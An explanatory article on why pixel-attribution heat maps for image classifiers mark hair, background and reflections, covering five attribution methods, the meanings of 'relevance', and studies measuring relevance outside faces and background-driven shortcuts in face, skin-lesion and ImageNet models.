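# Why explanations of image models mark hair, background and reflections as relevant, and whether semantic segmentation should filter them out

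## What does it mean when an explanation marks a pixel as relevant?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label with a score. Nobody can read the reasons for a label from the millions of numbers inside such a network, so researchers have built separate methods to explain its output. The common kind for images is pixel attribution, which gives every pixel in a picture a score for its part in one prediction. Colouring the pixels by these scores makes a heat map, in which red usually marks pixels that raise the label's score and blue marks pixels that lower it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the literature uses "attribution", "relevance" and "contribution" for the same pixel score.

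Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a hospital patient "pain". A clinician would expect the heat map to highlight the brows, eyes and mouth, but it highlights the hair and part of the wall behind the shoulder. Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) report a similar result in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*. They trained a network to detect action units, the single muscle movements into which specialists divide a facial expression. Unit 4, for instance, is the lowering of the brows, and certain combinations of units may indicate pain. In some photographs where the network correctly detected a lowered brow, the heat map marked the white background in the lower part of the picture as relevant.

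Rieger and colleagues suspected biased training data or an overfitted network. They may be right, but their suspicion rests on the assumption that red on the background means the network used the background. Whether red means this depends on how the explanation method computes it.

### Five ways to compute the scores

A picture is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, with three per pixel if it is in colour. S(x) is the model's score for the class in question, and Rᵢ is the relevance of xᵢ. For colour images, most methods add up the three relevances for each pixel at the end.

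The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel value by a derivative:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ increases slightly. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product of xᵢ and this derivative as a first-order estimate of how much setting the pixel to zero would lower the output. The estimate is exact for a linear model. Deep networks are not linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example where it fails: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Reducing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at x = 2, so the derivative and the relevance there are both zero.

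Derivatives also don't show whether a pixel is evidence for a class, only that changing the pixel affects the class score. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The dog's pixels have non-zero derivatives for the class "cat", because removing the dog would change the cat score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score itself. Each neuron j then passes its relevance down to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

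Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. A neuron with relevance 8 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The relevance in each layer, including the pixels, therefore adds up to the score.

Bach and colleagues show that many ways of dividing the score satisfy that sum, including a useless one that gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic rule and gradient times input give identical maps in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Practitioners have since begun using different sharing rules in different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes and tests this approach, and Rieger and colleagues adapted the best of those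 schemes for their face images.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs the flat-curve problem by taking the gradient along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline b and runs in a straight line to the picture:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In effect, the method fades the picture in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient over all stages, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Usually 20 to 300 stages are enough. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b). In the flat-curve example, the input now receives the full 1 because the path crosses the slope before it reaches the plateau. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an uninformative reference input that the model scores near zero. For images this is often an all-black picture, so a black pixel always scores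 zero.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and keeps a rough record of where the pattern occurred. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight αₖ for each map Aₖ, namely the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid, and then add up the weighted maps:

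heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The ReLU discards negative values, so a Grad-CAM map shows only support for the class. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measures 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches it over the full image, so the map is too coarse to follow a hairline.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the picture with random sets of patches greyed out, run the model on every copy, and look for the linear model g that best reproduces the results, which means the g that minimises

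Σ π(z) · (S(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is a copy of the image with some patches greyed out, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are intact, and π(z) is a weight that grows as the copy gets closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the relevance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a few patches in the explanation, ten in their image example. They note that LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere and no pattern of missing patches can reveal its effect.

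All five methods compare the photograph with something else, at least implicitly. For LIME, this is a set of copies with grey holes; for integrated gradients, it is the baseline; for the derivatives, it is a very slightly different version of the photograph. A different comparison may change the scores even if the model and the photograph stay the same. The formulas contain the model's score, the pixel values and the numbers inside the network, but not the true label or the other photographs in the training data.

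### Three senses of "relevant"

People use the word "relevant" for at least three properties of a pixel. The first is dependence, which means that changing only that pixel changes the model's output. The second is association, which means that across many pictures the pixel's value carries information about the true label, whether or not any model uses it. The third is expectation, which means that an expert judging the picture would look there.

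*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, which can be illustrated with a face. Let y be 1 for pain and 0 for no pain. The input x₁ measures the shadow between the brows, which deepens when they draw down. The input x₂ measures the brightness of the wall, which depends on the lamp and not on the patient. Light washes out shadow, so x₁ = y − x₂. Since x₁ + x₂ = y, the best model adds the two inputs and is always right.

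If a patient is in pain and the lamp gives x₂ = 0.4, the shadow measures 0.6 and the model's score is 1. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a black baseline all assign 0.6 to the brows and 0.4 to the wall. The example can also include two inputs that the model ignores because it is already perfect without them: an open mouth, which often accompanies pain, and a pillow, which in this imaginary hospital appears more often behind patients in pain.

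| Input | Relevance score | Output depends on it | Associated with pain | Expert would look there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow between the brows | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Brightness of the wall | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| Open mouth | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Pillow | 0 | no | yes | no |

The three senses agree only on the brows. The wall is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the label that still improves the prediction. The pillow predicts the label in this hospital's photographs, but not for a reason anyone intended, so it would be a shortcut if a model relied on it.

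Whether the model's score depends on the wall can vary with how the wall is changed. Repainting it in an image editor changes the score. But if someone turns up the real lamp, the wall brightens, the shadow fades by the same amount, and the score stays at 1. Because of such cases, Haufe and colleagues doubt that a phrase like "the model uses this feature" has one clear meaning.

A related dispute concerns Shapley values, a family of methods that score an input by the average change in output when it joins different subsets of the other inputs. The dispute is over what should replace the inputs left out of a subset. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), replacements drawn without regard to the remaining inputs are true to the model, because they test its behaviour on any input, realistic or not. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that such replacements routinely create combinations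 that never occur in practice, such as a brightly lit wall behind a face in the dark. Replacements that fit the remaining inputs are true to the data, but any errors in estimating what fits carry over into the scores. The 2020 paper says the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a lending model's decision needs to know about the model, while a biologist searching gene-activity data for the genes that matter needs to know about the data.

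Heat maps are often presented without a stated purpose, and readers confuse one sense of "relevant" with another. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) repeats the argument that people told a feature is "important" tend to assume it has a real statistical link with the thing the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues describe how this may lead a radiologist who sees high scores on tissue known to have no association with cancer to dismiss the model as wrong. The radiologist is inferring association from scores that, in most attribution methods, are meant to measure only the model's dependence on a feature.

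### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about language models, but the same definitions apply to images.

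An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. In the example above, a map with 0.4 on the wall is faithful to the model but looks wrong. A program that painted the brows red on every photograph, whatever the classifier did, would look right but explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. They worry most about a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to someone who acts on it, such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong about some inputs.

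Tests of faithfulness usually alter the image. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the heat maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for an older gradient method, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but its maps still matched the score changes only loosely. Such tests also check only whether the model's output depends on a pixel. Removing the wall from the example makes the predictions worse, so a map that marks the wall passes. Haufe and colleagues object that researchers then treat passing as proof that the explanation is correct.

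Other tests assume from the start where relevance should fall. Kohlbrenner and colleagues rate a map by how much of its positive relevance falls inside a box around the object. They acknowledge that this presumes the model decides mainly by the object rather than its surroundings. When they tested this assumption, covering the object lowered the class score more than covering everything else did. The assumption held reasonably well for their two networks and everyday photographs. A network that analyzes faces would need its own check before anyone could count relevance outside the brows as a fault in the map.

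### Where the names of face parts come from

None of the five formulas contains a term for hair, eyes or walls. Bach and colleagues state that their methods involve no segmentation and need no labels on individual pixels, and the same is true of the other gradient methods. LIME does divide the picture into superpixels, but it groups neighbouring pixels by similarity, so dark hair against a dark wall may well end up in a single superpixel. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the patches by hand, lists this lack of semantic understanding among LIME's weaknesses. The division limits what the explanation can express because, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out, it defines which regions can receive a score. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over image segments and often outlines whole objects, but Kapishnikov and colleagues, who designed it, stress that nothing in the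 algorithm selects segments to match human perception.

When a report states that a heat map "marks the hair", the attribution method supplied only the scores. The word "hair" often comes from a person looking at the picture, but it can also come from semantic segmentation, in which a second model labels every pixel with the kind of thing it shows. For faces, this task is called face parsing. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) averages Grad-CAM scores within each of 19 regions, including skin, brows, eyes, lips, hair, eyeglasses, clothing and background. Where a dataset has no ready-made region masks, a face-parsing network predicts them.

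The name of a region identifies where the relevant pixels are, but not which of their visual properties mattered. Sarridis and colleagues point out that if hair scores high for a gender classifier, the score alone cannot show which property of the hair made the difference, such as its blond color.

A region's name also doesn't determine whether the region is a nuisance, meaning a part of the picture that an expert expects to be irrelevant to the task. Grey hair is good evidence of a person's age but irrelevant to whether that person is in pain. A face parser returns the same hair mask in both cases, so somebody has to decide for each task whether hair is a nuisance. The answer can differ even within one study. Rieger and colleagues drew a separate box for every action unit, so relevance near the brows counts in favour of the map when the network detects a lowered brow and against it when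 the network detects parted lips.

The expert's list may also be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients mark pixels on the leaf as well as the insect, and they acknowledge that the surroundings may have contributed to the prediction. Haufe and colleagues warn that a medical model may use statistical patterns that no human has noticed, and an expert who had ruled out in advance the region containing them would then reject a correct explanation.

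## How much relevance falls outside the expected parts of a face?

Much of the early evidence consists of a few heat maps and a researcher's description of them. In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019) retrained VGG-Face, a network built to recognise people, to distinguish pain, disgust and happiness. Most of their images were frames from BioVid, a video dataset whose makers heated volunteers' right arms to cause pain and showed them images to evoke emotions. The team used about 24,000 frames per class, split them into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four. The network labelled 67% of the frames correctly in the best of the five rounds and 59% on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The average comes from the master's thesis behind the article, Weitz (2018), *Applying Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Deep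 Learning Networks to Decode Facial Expressions*.

The team explained the best version of the network with both LRP and LIME. LRP marked mostly the eyes, nose and mouth, for both "pain" and "happiness". LIME, set to show the five most important patches, marked the area between the eyes but also patches outside the face, including part of the neck. In a photograph from another dataset, of patients with shoulder pain, a patch of hair supported the label "pain" while parts of the face counted against it. Background patches also counted against the label in some of the emotion pictures. Both methods explained the same network, so their results differ because they compute relevance differently. A reader who saw only the LRP maps would have formed a different idea of the network from one who saw only LIME's.

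Weitz and colleagues suggest that the marked hair partly explains the network's poor accuracy. That is hard to establish from eight photographs, without measured shares of relevance or a more accurate network for comparison. The thesis is broader, with seven explanation methods and 16 BioVid frames of four people, but the network mislabelled ten of those frames, so most of the maps explain wrong predictions. In the thesis, Weitz set LIME to show at most three supporting patches per picture and describes them as lying on the nose, cheeks, eyes, forehead and mouth. Some of the relevance outside the face in the later article may therefore come from displaying more patches. LIME also took about eight minutes per picture, against one to five seconds for LRP, so it is slow for checking thousands of images.

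Other sources differ on how much relevance falls outside the facial features. *What makes a smile?*, a set of conference slides by Rasamoelina, Cik and colleagues on an expression classifier, shows a Grad-CAM map with the hair marked most strongly and the facial features after it, but gives no numbers. *Genetic syndromes screening by facial recognition technology* (2021) reports that, for a network that screens children's photographs for genetic syndromes, the maps matched the facial features well in 217 pictures and spread to hair or clothes in 11, or about 5%. The two results come from different tasks and networks, and neither source sets a numerical threshold for when a region counts as marked.

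### The inside share

Rieger and colleagues replaced such descriptions with a measurement. For the box they had drawn for each action unit, they computed what can be called the inside share, a measure adapted from Kohlbrenner and colleagues:

μ = R_inside / R_total

R_inside is the positive relevance inside the box, and R_total is the positive relevance in the whole image. If the positive relevance in an image totals 8 and the box contains 6 of it, μ is 6/8 = 0.75. The calculation excludes negative relevance, which counts against the action unit.

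Software located 68 landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and selected landmarks set the edges of each box. The network had been trained on two collections of posed expressions, the Actor Study and Extended Cohn-Kanade (CK+). The team measured the share on both collections and on the shoulder-pain patients, whose images were not in the training data. This gave 23 averages, one for each combination of action unit and dataset with enough pictures.

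The averages run from 0.20 to 0.736. Rieger and colleagues write that μ "hardly exceeds the value of 0.5", which is a fair summary, since 14 of the 23 averages are below 0.5 and three are exactly 0.50, but six are above it. The highest is for the wrinkled nose in CK+. The same action unit averaged only 0.36 in the Actor Study, so the share depends heavily on the photographs as well as on the network and the muscle movement. The shares for the unseen patients were no lower overall than those for the actors.

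Some of the averages are based on very few images. The one for a raised upper lip among the patients is based on seven, while others are based on more than 10,000. All of them include only images in which the network correctly detected the action unit, so they don't show where relevance falls when the network misses a movement or detects one that isn't there.

A low inside share can also come from relevance on other parts of the face, rather than on hair or wall. The box for a lowered brow leaves out the mouth and chin, so relevance there counts as "outside", just like relevance on the background. Rieger and colleagues chose the maps with relevance on the white background to illustrate a low share. These examples show that relevance can fall on the background in both the actors' and the patients' photographs, but the paper gives no count of such maps.

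### Comparing the share with the area

An inside share μ of 0.5 means that half of the relevance falls outside the target box. Whether that is a poor result depends on the size of the box. If relevance were spread evenly over the image, a box covering a fraction a of the image would contain a fraction a of the relevance. The ratio μ / a is therefore more useful than μ alone.

If a box covers a fifth of the image and has an inside share of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the box holds two and a half times as much relevance as it would if relevance were spread evenly. The other half of the relevance is spread over the remaining 80% of the pixels, so an average pixel inside the box has four times as much relevance as an average pixel outside it. If the box covered 60% of the image instead, the same inside share would give a ratio of 0.83, and an average pixel inside would have less relevance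 than one outside.

The pictures in this study measured 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total. A box covering a fifth of that area leaves about 10,000 pixels outside. If these hold half of the positive relevance, each carries on average 0.005% of the total, which may be too faint to see in a heat map. A map can therefore look well focused even when half of its positive relevance lies outside the box. Rieger and colleagues do not report the areas of their boxes, so readers cannot convert their 23 averages into ratios. Their conclusion that the network's decisions are "not reasonable" is stronger than the shares alone support.

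### Boxes and polygons

A box around a facial feature also includes some of the area around it. In *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Finzel and colleagues (2023) point out that the box for a wrinkled nose even includes some background. They replaced the boxes with polygons that follow the landmarks closely and measured the same network again. The table shows the average share of relevance that falls inside the regions for CK+, with the 2020 results for comparison.

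| Action unit | Box, 2020 | Box, 2023 | Polygon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, brows lowered | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.118 |
| 6, cheeks raised | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.144 |
| 7, eyelids tightened | 0.520 | 0.499 | 0.097 |
| 9, nose wrinkled | 0.736 | 0.492 | 0.195 |
| 10, upper lip raised | 0.516 | 0.350 | 0.339 |
| 25, lips parted | 0.350 | 0.413 | 0.211 |
| 26, jaw dropped | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.143 |
| 27, mouth stretched | 0.341 | 0.463 | 0.203 |

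No polygon reached 0.5 on either dataset. The lowest average for this network was 0.038, for tightened eyelids in the Actor Study. A second network, a VGG-16 trained on a wider mix of photographs, had lower shares, from 0.008 for a raised chin to 0.239 for a raised upper lip.

The two box columns differ more than expected for the same network and the same kind of box. The value for the wrinkled nose, for example, drops from 0.736 to 0.492. Finzel and colleagues located the landmarks with different software, which may account for part of the gap. If so, the measure is sensitive to the exact position of the box edges, and a difference of 0.1 between two studies means little.

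For the lowered brow, the share of relevance falls from 0.579 in the box to 0.118 in the polygon, and Finzel and colleagues infer that the relevance is widely spread. This doesn't follow without knowing the areas of the two regions. If the box covers 20% of the image and the polygon 2%, the box has 2.9 times the relevance it would have under an even spread, and the polygon has 5.9 times. Relevance is then more concentrated in the polygon, where an expert would want it. If the polygon covers 10%, its ratio is only 1.2 and the inference looks right. For the raised upper lip, the share hardly changes between the box and the polygon. Finzel and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned the right region, but the same thing would happen if the two regions were nearly the same size.

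Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for region size, and they recommend a weighted version of the measure. They also mention that many pixels with very low relevance, scattered across the image, could lower the share for every polygon.

Size is unlikely to explain everything. A network can evidently detect a facial movement well even when little of the relevance falls in the expected place. For parted lips, the VGG-16 network was among the best performers on the test photographs, with an F1 score of 0.69 (F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but the polygon contained only 3.6% of the positive relevance. For the raised upper lip, the F1 score was 0.19 and the polygon contained 23.9%.

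### Counting pixels by face part

Boxes and polygons only divide a picture into inside and outside. Measuring how much of the outside is hair or background requires labels for those regions. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent measurement, uses a face parser to label them. It covers nine face recognition networks and photographs of 1,000 celebrities, with 10 to 20 pictures of each.

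A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two photographs of the same person should produce similar embeddings. Because the network gives no label such as "pain" to explain, the team adapted a relative of Grad-CAM to explain the similarity between two pictures of one person. Their method multiplies the activation at each position by its gradient and keeps only positive contributions. The face parser then assigns each activated pixel to one of 19 regions.

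Each column in the resulting tables is one network, and each cell gives the percentage of activated pixels that lie in a region. The percentages count pixels rather than add up relevance, so a pixel just above the cutoff counts as much as the strongest one in the picture. They cannot be compared directly with inside shares. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the nine networks, and the last row adds up the regions outside the face.

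| Region | All activated pixels | Strongest 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheeks, forehead and other facial skin | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% |
| Hair, background, neck, clothes, hats and jewellery | 19.7–28.9% | 9.1–18.7% |

Between a fifth and nearly a third of all activated pixels lay outside the face. Among the strongest 1%, this fell to between a tenth and a fifth. The paper does not give the regions' areas, so these figures have the same problem as the inside share. The background may have 8% of the activated pixels simply because it is large. Comparing the two columns partly avoids this problem, because the areas are the same in both. The nose makes up a much larger share of the strongest pixels than of all activated pixels, while hair and background make up a smaller share. Strong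 activation is concentrated in the middle of the face, whereas weak activation spreads over most of the picture.

Individual pictures can differ widely from these averages. For one person, the background contained 5.7% of the strongest pixels on average, but this ranged from 0.3% to 28.2% across pictures. The results also vary by layer. In one network, hair had 21% of the activated pixels in the first layer and 7% in a later one. Another table in the paper assigns that 21% to the nose, but the text supports the figure for hair, since it describes unusually high activation on hair in the first layer.

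Borsukiewicz and colleagues also checked whether the marked pixels affect the output. Blackening the 1% that their method ranked highest lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen pixels. The marked pixels therefore matter as a group, but most of them are on the face, so the test doesn't show whether the minority on hair and background matter too.

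Hair is also less clearly a nuisance here than in pain detection, because a hairstyle, unlike the background, gives some information about who a person is, even if it can change overnight.

The earlier studies of expressions and syndromes cover networks from 2018 to 2023, so their numbers are best read as historical. The 2025 measurement also uses older networks, nine convolutional designs from the 2010s. It shows that widely available recognition models still place relevance outside the face, though less than the inside shares might suggest. No comparable figures have turned up for the large general-purpose models that people now use to interpret photographs.

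### Reflections on glasses

Glare is the least documented of the suspected distractions. No study has turned up that measures how much relevance falls on reflections. The result chapters of Weitz's thesis describe relevance on eyes, noses, foreheads and backgrounds, but not on glare or glasses.

A lack of labelled pictures may be part of the reason. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) reports that no published dataset labels reflections on glasses, and it found no study of how they affect the accuracy of face recognition. The survey calls it plausible that strong reflections reduce accuracy, since they hide the region around the eyes. An international standard for facial images forbids flash reflections that cover the eyes, so compliant pictures contain few examples to study.

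Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that glasses as a whole account for only 0.7% to 1.4% of the strongest pixels when averaged over everyone, but most of the people in such an average may not be wearing any. Among ten people they examined individually, the share ranged from zero to 15%. For the person with 15%, the two eyes together received only 0.2%, compared with about 4% for someone without glasses. The face parser had probably labelled the whole lens as "eyeglasses", including anything visible through it or reflected in it, so the 15% could come from the frame, the eyes behind the lenses or glare.

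## When does a model really use hair, glasses or background to decide?

In the hospital example, a pillow appears more often behind patients in pain. A network that trained on those photographs would probably learn to use the pillow. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to lower its loss, which for a classifier is usually the average, over all training photographs, of

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. It depends only on p, so for a given p it is the same whether the network used a brow or a pillow.

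Suppose that half the patients are in pain, that the brows alone indicate the right label in 85% of photographs and the pillow alone in 90%, and that the two cues err independently. A network that uses only the brows can reduce its loss to 0.42, while one that uses both cues can reach 0.22, so training favours using the pillow too. Because the pillow is more reliable, the network that uses both cues follows it when they disagree, and is right in 90% of all photographs. In a second hospital that hands out pillows at random, that network would be right only half the time, while the one that uses only the brows would still be right 85% of the time.

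Test photographs from the first hospital would not expose the problem, because they show the same pillows. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, warn that models use any correlation that lowers the loss, whether or not it makes clinical sense. If a heat map marks the pillow in such a network, it correctly shows a fault in the model.

A relevance map alone cannot show that a model uses a region to decide, since relevance on a pillow can have other causes. Running the same network on altered pictures, as in the masking tests above, gives better evidence because it shows whether that network depends on the altered region. If researchers instead train a new network on the altered pictures, its accuracy shows how much information the pictures still contain, which may be more than the original network used.

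### Shirt collars in campaign photographs

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) trained one network on men and another on women to tell left-wing from right-wing politicians. They used photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections and labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party.

The team expected some shortcuts and removed them in advance. Danish left-wing parties use red and right-wing parties use blue, so they converted every photograph to greyscale. They left out 118 candidates who did not appear to be of European origin, because this group ran for left-wing parties far more often. They also cropped each picture to a small square around the face.

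The model apparently still used one shortcut, because averaged Grad-CAM maps showed relevance mostly on the face for women but often outside it for men, where shirt collars seemed to matter. The team therefore cropped the men's pictures again to leave only the face, and trained and tested on the new versions. Accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, while guessing would give 50%.

The network still beat guessing without collars and background, so they can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that they contributed at all is weaker. Rasmussen and colleagues report no significance test for the four-point gap. The test set held about 15% of the men, or roughly 340 photographs if the exclusions removed men and women in equal proportion. With a sample that small, an accuracy near 63% is uncertain by about five points either way. The second crop also removed everything around the face at once, so the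 four points can't be attributed to collars in particular.

Relevance on the face may not necessarily reflect anatomy either, because candidates can choose their expression for a photo just as they choose their clothes. Candidates whom the networks rated as more right-wing also tended to look happier, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women.

### The dispute over sexual orientation

The same ambiguity led to a much more heated dispute over *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), which used photographs from a US dating website. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the classifier told them apart 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski considered the results consistent with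 a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

*Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, 2018) proposed a less biological explanation. The published composite face of a gay man wore glasses, while the composite of a heterosexual man did not. Their survey of 8,000 Americans found average differences between the groups in make-up, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that heterosexual men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and heterosexual women from above, which changes the apparent shape of the jaw and forehead.

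A survey can show that such cues were available and that training would have rewarded their use, but not that the classifier used them. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested this more directly with 20,910 new dating photographs. The replicated network reached an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women. A new model, given only faces so blurred that little remained beyond brightness and broad areas of colour, reached 63% and 72%. Most of the accuracy above chance could therefore be achieved without fine facial detail.

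Leuner also found that the replicated models' predictions remained stable when people deliberately changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, and that head angle did not correlate with orientation in the new photographs. These results are evidence against the models relying on the specific cues the critics had named. They don't resolve the critics' broader objection, because a dating photograph reflects grooming, lighting and lifestyle as well as anatomy, and none of these experiments separates anatomy from the rest.

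### Swapping the background

It is easier to separate an object from its surroundings than a face from its grooming. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. They cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph.

Pasting leaves artificial edges that might confuse a network on their own. To control for this, the team made one set with backgrounds from the object's own class and another with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same kind of pasting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

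For ResNet-50, a widely used network, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Random backgrounds thus lowered accuracy by 20 points, but the same-class control shows that only 6 of those points come from a mismatch between background and class. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 across five trained only on the nine classes. Each comparison tested the same network on both kinds of background, so the gap measures how much that network itself depends on the background.

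Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These labelled around 40 to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on pictures without objects. When the background no longer predicted the label, the network learned little from it, as the loss formula would suggest. In the two photographs for which the paper shows heat maps of both networks, relevance also moved towards the object, so the maps reflected a real change in the model.

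### Diagnosing skin lesions without the lesion

In medical images, the surroundings can be surprisingly informative. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions while hiding more and more of the lesion. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, which is 50% for guessing.

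The table shows the AUCs from the 2020 follow-up. Every network was trained on images from the ISIC Archive, an international collection. The middle column shows results on other ISIC images, and the last shows results on a separate teaching atlas.

| Visible to the network | ISIC | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Skin and outline of a blackened lesion | 77.3% | 72.3% |
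| Skin around a black box over the lesion | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Skin around a box covering about 70% of the picture | 71.1% | 71.5% |

Once the lesion is blackened, its colour and texture can't explain the remaining performance. The box also rules out the shape of the lesion's border, and the larger box removes most of the information about its size. Networks trained on completely black pictures scored 50%, so the procedure does not produce good scores by itself. The atlas results show that the effect is not unique to ISIC, although Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share some biases.

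The 2019 paper stresses that these networks beat the dermatologists' 67%, but that figure comes from a separate test with 100 pictures, so the comparison is only rough.

The boxes also leaked information. In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training picture. With the large box on top, the images showed little more than the box's position and, for the biggest lesions, its size, yet a network still scored 59.8% on ISIC. So only about 11 of the 21 points above guessing in the table's last row depended on the visible skin and whatever lay on it.

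The 71% also doesn't measure how much an ordinary lesion classifier depends on the background, because those networks had only the background to learn from. When the lesion stayed visible, averaging the background lowered the AUC only from 86.3% to 81.5%.

Hair was an obvious possible explanation, along with rulers, ink marks, dark corners and other traces of the examination. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven such artefacts by hand. Networks could detect hair easily, with an AUC of 94%, but none of the seven had more than a modest correlation with malignancy, so using any one of them would probably help little in classification. The team suspects that the models combine many weak cues or pick up differences between cameras that people cannot see. If the models use camera differences, a heat map would have no nameable object to mark.

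### Do current models still depend on background?

Newer image models still have this problem. Many use vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and exchange information between them. Vision-language models also learn from captions or answer questions in words.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. All 35 became less accurate as the background became less related, losing about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. The trend remained when they controlled for the object's size and position. However, it depends on how relatedness is measured. They used distances between classes inside trained classifiers, and distances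 based on word meanings gave different curves.

When shown only backgrounds, six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, choosing from about a thousand labels. But they relied mostly on the object, since their accuracy was only about 12 to 16 percentage points lower when it appeared on a plain background than in the original photographs.

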